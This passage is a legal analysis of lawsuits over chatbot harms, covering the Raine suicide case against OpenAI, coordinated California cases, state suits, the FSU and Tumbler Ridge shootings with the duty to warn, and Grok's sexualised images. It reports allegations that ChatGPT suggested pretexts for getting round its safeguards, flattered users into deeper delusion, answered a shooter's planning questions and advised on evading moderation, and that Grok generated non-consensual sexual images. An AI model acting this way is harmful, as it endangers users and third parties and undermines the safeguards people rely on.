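OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software-based service". That position has some support in California, where the Raines are suing. In October 2023, the Los Angeles judge in the state's coordinated social media cases dismissed the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue, as she recounted in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). A federal judge in California took a middle course on similar claims, examining the platforms feature by feature. Neither ruling binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases. The case for treating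 a social network as a product is also weaker than it is for a chatbot, because a social network's main business is connecting people with each other.

If the Raines lose this argument, they can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under California's product liability law, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. California also doesn't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could therefore use the parental controls that OpenAI introduced a month after the suit to support a strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

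Lawyers may also disagree about what the "design" of a language model is, since, as National Law Review pointed out, no specific piece of programming produces a given answer. This makes it harder to identify a faulty part and propose a better one. But most of what the families criticise resulted from identifiable decisions. OpenAI decided to give ChatGPT a memory of personal details, to release a model with a flattering manner, and to let flagged conversations continue.

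### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse

Misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability in California only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Someone who uses a lawnmower to trim a hedge, for example, has misused it, but the manufacturer can reasonably foresee that misuse.

OpenAI will struggle to meet this standard. Its terms forbid users to ask about self-harm, which suggests it could imagine them doing so. It had also written rules about suicide for its models and run software that flagged Adam's messages. Adam's conversations were very long, and on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

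OpenAI's better argument is that Adam got around the safeguards on purpose. Hyperdimensional noted that, according to the parents' own complaint, he often did so by giving the model a false reason for his questions. When a user deceives the model this way, OpenAI has regarded the failure as the human's, as in the shoplifting example from the first Model Spec. The parents respond that ChatGPT suggested the pretext. The defence also applies only to the messages in which Adam hid his intentions, and he was open about them in many of the messages his parents quote.

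A jury can reduce the damages if it decides that the user was partly to blame, even if the misuse was foreseeable. It would judge Adam against a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience, an easier standard to meet than the one for adults.

### What caused the death

OpenAI says that Adam had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Even if true, these facts don't settle whether OpenAI is liable. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which means more than a trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. A liable defendant is also responsible for the full harm they caused, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a driver who runs over a man with brittle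 bones must pay for all the fractures.

The Raines still have to persuade a jury that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. They have an unusually full record because every message to the chatbot survives. But the logs can't show what he would have done if the conversation had stopped. He might have told his mother or found another website.

Courts are more reluctant to hold others liable for a suicide than for most deaths. They traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines would reply that the pastors had only failed to prevent a death, whereas ChatGPT actively contributed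 to one. The content of particular messages is therefore very important, because *Nally* is a serious obstacle if ChatGPT only failed to respond well to Adam's distress.

The amended claim of intentional misconduct could help the parents here. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decided that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, even a voluntary one. But the evidence the Raines have made public is about whether OpenAI relaxed a safeguard to keep users talking, and doing that is different from intending to distress them.

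OpenAI will not be able to blame earlier illness in every case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT drew him into conversations about life as suffering, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If they prove this, OpenAI will need a different explanation for his death.

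### Section 230 and generated text

OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what other people post on them. Courts may not treat a site as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user defames somebody on Facebook, for example, the victim can normally sue the user but not Facebook. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

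OpenAI would have difficulty claiming protection under Section 230 because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies to Adam. It would need a court to find that it had no part in developing the text its own model produced. The company could argue that a model only recombines text by human authors in response to a user's instructions, much as a search engine displays extracts. But a search engine shows passages from existing web pages, while ChatGPT generated sentences for Adam about his life. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content falls outside the protection. His remark has no legal force, but it closely follows the wording of the statute.

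The Raines have a second response that doesn't depend on who the author was, because some of their claims are about features, such as missing age checks, rather than particular words. Plaintiffs in the social media cases have used this approach with some success, although the Los Angeles judge ruled that Section 230 still protected certain features. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her ruling doesn't help either side on this point.

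### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech, including in civil suits between private parties. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots said. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was protected speech. The company could have raised the point again with more evidence, but the case settled first.

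An older California case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), favours OpenAI. The parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over songs their son had been listening to. An appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the claim because the songs were artistic works and did not urge anyone to act immediately. The court also reasoned that a jury verdict against Osbourne would have made other artists afraid to write about despair.

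But Osbourne recorded his songs for the general public and knew nothing about the young man, whereas ChatGPT answered one person who had told it that he was suicidal. Such speech can be a crime in California, which punishes anyone who deliberately aids, advises or encourages another person's suicide. Four of the early lawsuits against OpenAI cite this law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Those families still have to find a human who acted deliberately, because a model is not a legal person and OpenAI's employees did not read the conversations as they happened.

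OpenAI's two speech defences are in tension. The Section 230 defence requires ChatGPT's words to be somebody else's, while a claim to free speech of its own would make them OpenAI's. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, and a defence based on the listener's rights avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting in Florida. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported the widow's objections in October 2026.

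### Dividing $10 million

If the case reaches a verdict, the jury may have to divide the blame, because OpenAI listed comparative fault among its defences. Under this rule, a court reduces the damages by the victim's percentage of the blame. California applies the rule to strict product liability as well as negligence.

Suppose the parents of another teenager sue a chatbot's developer and a private school whose counsellor ignored a warning. The jury puts the damages at $10 million, with $2 million for economic loss, such as funeral costs and the financial support the child would have given, and $8 million for non-economic loss, mainly the loss of the child's love and company. The jury finds the developer 50% at fault, the school 30% and the teenager 20%.

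| | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (50%) | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| School (30%) | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $3 million |
| Teenager's share, which nobody pays (20%) | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $2 million |
| All damages | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |

The parents receive $8 million if both defendants can pay. If the school is bankrupt, they receive $5.6 million. Under California law, the developer must then pay all of the recoverable economic loss, $1.6 million, including the school's part. But since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, a defendant owes only its own percentage of the non-economic loss, which for the developer is $4 million.

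A developer therefore has a good financial reason to blame other people. Every ten percentage points of fault that the jury shifts from the developer to the school saves the developer $800,000 in non-economic damages, whether or not the school can pay. This may explain why OpenAI mentioned the people who Adam said had ignored him. A jury can assign a share to someone who isn't a defendant, but only if that person was legally at fault, and a friend usually has no legal duty to respond to a cry for help. Some American courts also refuse to count a suicide as the victim's own fault when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

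The developer in the example could owe the full $10 million if the jury finds that it committed an intentional wrong. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a case about a man who died after a struggle with sheriff's deputies, the California Supreme Court held that Proposition 51 does not reduce an intentional wrongdoer's liability to account for other people's negligence. The ruling gives the Raines another reason to allege intentional misconduct, but they would have to prove an intentional wrong against Adam himself, and a reckless business decision might not be enough.

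### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025. A week later the lawyers who filed them asked the courts to put all eight cases, including the Raines', before one judge. Five of the eight concerned people who had died, aged between 16 and 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had caused them serious psychological harm.

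On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). They are now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. One judge manages the cases together and decides the legal questions they share, but unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and its own damages.

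OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination lets the company argue points such as the product question once, and a win would count against every family. The Raines had the oldest case, and Murphy's order paused it with the rest until a new judge took over. The other families had reason to want coordination because they could share the cost of experts and of searching OpenAI's documents. Their lawyers also told the court that few appellate rulings dealt with chatbot harms, so separate judges might well have reached inconsistent results.

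The proceeding included about two dozen suits in July 2026, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of suits at 33 on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

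### A murder-suicide in two courts

One of the coordinated cases concerns the death of a third party, the mother of a ChatGPT user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December. According to Fortune (2025), her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

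Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause it under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling essentially the same dispute. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, so OpenAI has to defend both suits at once. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*) and saw differences in the harms that the two estates alleged (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

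Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms or misused ChatGPT, so the defences that OpenAI raised against Adam Raine mostly don't apply to her. But the rules on comparative fault could greatly reduce her estate's damages. California juries may assign most of the blame to a killer even when the only defendant with money was merely negligent. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was shot outside a bar, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the gunman, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. The bar therefore owed only 20% of his non-economic damages. If a jury gave Soelberg 90% of the fault for his mother's death and OpenAI 10%, OpenAI would owe a tenth of the non-economic damages. Soelberg's own estate has an even harder case, because it is seeking compensation on behalf of the killer.

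### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had already done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints had long identical passages.

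The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. Like the Raines, they say the company made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. No court was reported to have ruled on these allegations by early December.

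The states are suing over deception, which avoids most of the questions that make the Raines' case difficult. A state must prove that OpenAI made a misleading claim to consumers, but it doesn't normally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Many consumer protection statutes don't require proof that anyone was injured. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service makes little difference, because a company may not mislead people about either. Section 230 does not protect statements that OpenAI wrote itself, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI also cannot use a customer's misuse of ChatGPT to excuse its own marketing.

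The states have to identify specific claims and show that they were false or misleading. "Safe" is a vague word, and OpenAI can point to published warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If the states win, courts can impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change how it treats children, but families such as the Raines would need their own lawsuits to recover damages for a death.

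## The Florida State University shooting and the duty to warn

When a ChatGPT user attacks a stranger, OpenAI can't rely on its terms of use or blame the victim, but it can blame the attacker, who is much more obviously at fault. The victims have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty despite the attacker's crime. Courts in Florida and California are considering this question in suits over two mass shootings, one at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025 and one in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026.

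### What Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT

On 17 April 2025, a gunman at FSU's student union in Tallahassee killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, who worked for a catering company. Police say the gunman was Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, and that he wounded six other people. Ikner pleaded not guilty, according to Particle News, and was due to stand trial in October 2026.

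Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), relies on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that Ikner wrote to ChatGPT over several months about loneliness, suicide, Nazism and earlier school shootings, and that ChatGPT identified guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to use them. According to the complaint, he asked how many victims a school shooting needed to make the national news, and ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths were usually enough. When he asked about the student union's busiest time, it told him weekday lunchtimes, and the shooting began just before noon on a Thursday.

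Many of these questions could be innocent on their own. Joshi argues that "any thinking human" who saw them together would have realised that Ikner was planning an attack. She objects to the answers ChatGPT gave and to OpenAI's failure to have a person review the account and alert the police, two complaints that the law treats very differently.

Other survivors have sued. Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that Reese Gourley had sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall also named Sam Altman as a defendant in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*.

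OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it. It has also invoked the First Amendment, and Joshi expects it to rely on Section 230.

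### Liability for another person's crime

In common-law countries, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from harm by others. A man who overhears two people planning a robbery and says nothing is not liable to the victims. The rule gives much less protection to people whose own conduct made the crime or injury more likely.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. Florida has a similar principle. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty of care to the people inside it.

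Joshi's objection to ChatGPT's answers fits this principle, and she doesn't need to prove any special relationship between OpenAI and Ikner. OpenAI can reply that nobody there invited a shooting the way the radio station invited people to race, and that a library offers the same facts about guns. Jay Edelson, who represents Tumbler Ridge victims as well as the Raines, rejects comparisons like the one to a library. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he told reporters, according to Claims Journal (2026).

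Joshi may find causation harder to establish than duty. Ikner studied at FSU and could have seen for himself when the student union was full. By Joshi's account, the shotgun that ChatGPT explained to him failed to fire, so he used a handgun. She also says that ChatGPT's flattery fed his delusions and emboldened him, which would be a more important contribution if she can prove it. OpenAI may argue that a deliberate murder breaks the chain of causation between any earlier carelessness and the deaths. But courts reject this argument when the risk of such a crime made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can't escape liability on the ground that a thief used them.

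A person can also be liable for giving something dangerous to someone plainly unfit to have it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a Florida store sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court allowed her claim against the store. Joshi similarly claims "negligent entrustment", arguing that OpenAI should have cut off Ikner's access. But the K-Mart clerk could see the buyer, whereas there are no reports that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's chats before the shooting, although the company's computers processed every word. Whether OpenAI "should have known" therefore depends on how closely a reasonable AI company would monitor its users.

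Joshi also argues, more ambitiously, that OpenAI took on a duty to the public when it promised in its charter to benefit "all of humanity". Florida does hold people to safety tasks they volunteer for. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), its Supreme Court let a family sue a company that had agreed to maintain streetlights, after a truck killed their son on an unlit road. But a mission statement doesn't commit a company to a specific task like maintaining streetlights. If courts treated such statements as legal undertakings, companies would soon stop making them.

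### What therapists owe to strangers

Some relationships create a duty to control a dangerous person or protect others from him. Parents have this duty for young children, and prisons have it for inmates. The best-known case extending the duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go, and the head of psychiatry told his staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

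The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue the therapists. When a therapist decides that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have decided this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The psychologist's call to the campus police did not defeat the parents' claim, because a call may not be enough to meet this duty.

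Courts and legislatures later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and did so within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours because he had not threatened an identifiable child. Therapists in California can now be liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* at all, although the state legislature has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police. The comparison with therapists therefore helps Joshi less in Florida than it would in California.

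The comparison with a therapist is also imperfect. Ikner told ChatGPT things that people usually tell a therapist, and OpenAI could cut him off or report him. But a therapist has met the patient, knows how to assess him and has few other patients. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and no person reads most of what they write. Detecting violent language with a filter is not the same as a professional judging whether the writer means it.

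In August 2025, OpenAI said that its software sends conversations about harming others to a small team of human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. The comparison with *Tarasoff* is much stronger once a reviewer has read the chats, because that person has the evidence, some training and the authority to act. But to hold OpenAI liable over Ikner, a court would need to go further and require the company to find him. It would also have to consider whether reviewers could have acted in time. Joshi says one of Ikner's exchanges about the shotgun took place after he had parked beside the student union. A refusal at that point would have been immediate, but a warning to the police might well have come too late.

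### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff did review the attacker's account. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

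Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI had flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) attributes these details to the Wall Street Journal. She later opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT.

OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account. After the shooting, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The dispute is over what the staff concluded in June. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reported that, according to the victims' complaints, the safety team found a credible risk of gun violence and the company overruled it. Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that the plaintiffs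 also allege the company kept quiet because a report to the police would have exposed how many violent conversations ChatGPT had, and might have endangered OpenAI's plans to go public. OpenAI said the account had not met its standard for telling the police, which required a credible and imminent threat.

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made that standard more flexible, because a user can be dangerous without stating a target, method and time. It said it would have reported the banned account under the new rules. The families probably can't use the change to prove negligence, just as the Raines can't use OpenAI's parental controls. British Columbia's government, which sued OpenAI in September, says the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

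Seven families or victims sued in April 2026, and thirty more plaintiffs followed in September. OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued the witnesses were in Canada and the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun rules. Those are serious reasons, but a move would also save OpenAI money if it lost, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at under C$500,000 and British Columbia doesn't compensate bereaved families for grief.

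OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the cases. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. In the motion, OpenAI denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Altman, like Larch's chief executive, could apologise without accepting liability.

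In the motion, OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Like the referrals in Adam Raine's chats, these figures help OpenAI defend the product. They also make it harder for the company to say it had no sign of danger, although a refusal by ChatGPT does not mean an employee knew about it.

OpenAI adds that, after several of these cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer model and said she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This supports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause the attack. But it also shows the weakness of refusing or banning a dangerous user without telling anyone, because the user can switch to another company that knows nothing about her.

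The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is an obstacle to the second claim. In that case, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social networks had aided the terrorist group Islamic State. The networks had hosted the group's posts and failed to remove them, and the court would not treat that inaction as help. The plaintiffs will argue that ChatGPT did more than host content. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. But aiding a crime normally requires knowledge of it, and the employees who reviewed the account in June might not have known about later conversations.

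A narrow rule would fit these facts better than either side's position. A court could decide that a company has no general duty to search for dangerous users but must take reasonable steps once trained staff conclude that a user is a serious threat. The families would still have to prove that OpenAI's staff reached that conclusion, that the user threatened people a court would consider identifiable, and that the police would have prevented the attack. As of 8 December, there were no reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is handling the cases in San Francisco, had ruled on either of OpenAI's motions.

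### The privacy case against a broad duty

A broad duty to report would affect many people who pose no danger. Suppose Larch has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. Larch would flag about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and confirmed 81 of the 90 attackers, Larch would still report about 1,000 innocent people to the police.

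People wrongly reported to the police would include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers making tasteless jokes. An armed police visit can itself be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental-health crisis. Companies would have an incentive to report doubtful cases, since they would be liable for missing an attacker but rarely for causing an unnecessary visit.

People might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have advised them to get help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* similarly argued that therapists' new duty to warn would discourage violent patients from seeking treatment. Some evidence supports this view. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicide rates by about 5%. The effect seems surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy,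 so it would be unwise to rely on the figure.

Privacy law does not prevent OpenAI from warning the police in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what American communications companies may disclose, has an exception for danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI asked Corley to seal Van Rootselaar's chats, it cited the Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. Corley refused on 3 December, finding that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT and that no public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy. The province had opposed it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reported that the company had earlier refused to give the province the chats.

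American law on child abuse images offers a compromise. Online companies must report such images when they know about them, but they don't have to search for them. Applied to violent threats, this rule would cover an account that reviewers had found dangerous and leave most private conversations alone. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing less. Lawmakers could require some basic monitoring to prevent this, but then they would have to justify government-ordered surveillance of private chats. Threats are also harder to recognise than illegal images, because so much depends on the writer's intent.

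### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), includes the FSU shooting among many examples of harm. The state accuses both defendants of negligence and of deceiving consumers, and it asks the court to declare ChatGPT's distribution in Florida a public nuisance.

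The nuisance claim would let Florida seek changes to ChatGPT without proving that OpenAI had a duty to warn Chabba. A Florida appeals court rejected a similar claim against gunmakers in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), partly because the gunmakers did not control their guns after selling them. OpenAI would have trouble using that defence because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it every day. The company moved the suit to federal court. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reported that in July the state asked to have the suit sent back and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous".

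Executives are liable for wrongs that they personally commit, direct or take part in, even when they act on the company's behalf. A trucking executive who orders mechanics to skip brake repairs can be liable for the resulting crash. But because the company is a separate legal person, its chief executive does not become responsible for a driver's accident just by holding the top job. Florida courts apply a similar test to consumer deception. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), an appeals court required the plaintiff to allege that the individual had participated directly.

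Florida has drafted its complaint to meet this test. It alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features to release and approved misleading marketing. Its strongest evidence is likely to be his public statements, such as his description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". To connect him to the shooting, the state needs to show that a particular decision of his made ChatGPT more likely to answer Ikner as it did. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families would have to show that Altman took part in the decision not to call the police or helped set the policy behind it.

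Altman lives in California, so he can also argue that Florida's courts have no power over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman who had been attacked at a convenience store in Florida sued the chain's chief executive, who worked in Texas. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could not sue him personally in Florida based on his work for the company outside the state. The state may need to show that Altman himself directed fraud or other intentional misconduct at Floridians. If the state succeeds, OpenAI or its insurers may still pay, since companies commonly cover such costs for their executives. The suit might then affect him mainly by making him testify and hand over documents.

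### The criminal investigation

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 after prosecutors read Ikner's chats, according to CyberScoop. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". When he announced the civil suit in June, he said the investigation was still open. No charges against OpenAI or Altman had been reported by early December.

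A company can usually be guilty of a crime only through the people who act for it, so prosecutors would have to base a case on what people at OpenAI did and knew. In Florida, someone who helps a murderer can be guilty of murder only if they intended the crime to happen, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of Ikner's plan. For manslaughter by culpable negligence, prosecutors would not have to prove an intention to kill, but they would have to prove that someone at OpenAI showed reckless disregard for human life. That is a much higher standard than the ordinary carelessness Joshi must prove.

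## Grok's sexualised images and blaming the user

After xAI's model Grok made sexualised images of real people, xAI's corporate group first responded by blaming the users who asked for them. In the shooting cases, OpenAI can say that ChatGPT only supplied words and that somebody else fired the gun. xAI can't make that argument about Grok, because the images it made were themselves the harm.

### How many images Grok made

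Grok has been part of the social network X since December 2024. Paying users could tag Grok's account, ask it to edit a photograph and get the result as a public reply. In December 2025 image generation opened to all X users, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. People now suing xAI say that users typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes". One plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January 2026. The next day she discovered that Grok had altered it and posted the result.

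Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, was another target. She told Nolan (*Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, 2026) that users had turned pictures from her X profile into sexualised images, including some that she said showed her as a minor. In one, her toddler's backpack was visible behind her.

The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, is that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images, used software to find the sexualised ones and scaled up the result. Only about 100 of the sampled images were sexualised pictures of children, so sampling error alone could make the 23,000 figure a fifth too high or too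 low.

CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and its researchers did not examine the prompts, so some of the 3 million images may show consenting adults or people who don't exist. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images of children sexual abuse material, but CCDH's category is broader than most legal definitions, so the number of illegal images is unknown. The New York Times, which counted more cautiously, still estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised pictures of women.

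### From warnings to limits

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's Safety account announced at the start of January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. X did not mention any fault in Grok. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told Nolan that Musk mocked people who were worried about the images and did not seriously try to stop the images for almost two weeks.

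xAI then began to restrict the tool. On 8 January it limited image generation on X, and the feature became available only to paying subscribers. A week later, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, which Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, called "a welcome development".

These measures left large gaps. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that people could still make sexualised images of individuals through Grok's website and its image generator, Grok Imagine. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok would make such images even when users said the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on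 the platform.

By adding limits, xAI showed that it had some control over what users could make. As with OpenAI's parental controls, plaintiffs probably can't use the limits to prove negligence, but if xAI disputes that a safer design was feasible, federal courts may admit them as evidence that it was.

### One group in every role

When a model causes harm through another company's product, most developers can blame that company. Larch, for example, could say that Harbour had agreed to check medical answers. The only outsiders xAI could blame were users, because it had bought X in March 2025. xAI trained Grok, X offered it to users, and the images spread on X. The same group could therefore retrain the model, block a request, stop Grok's account from posting, delete a picture and suspend the person who had asked for it.

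Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

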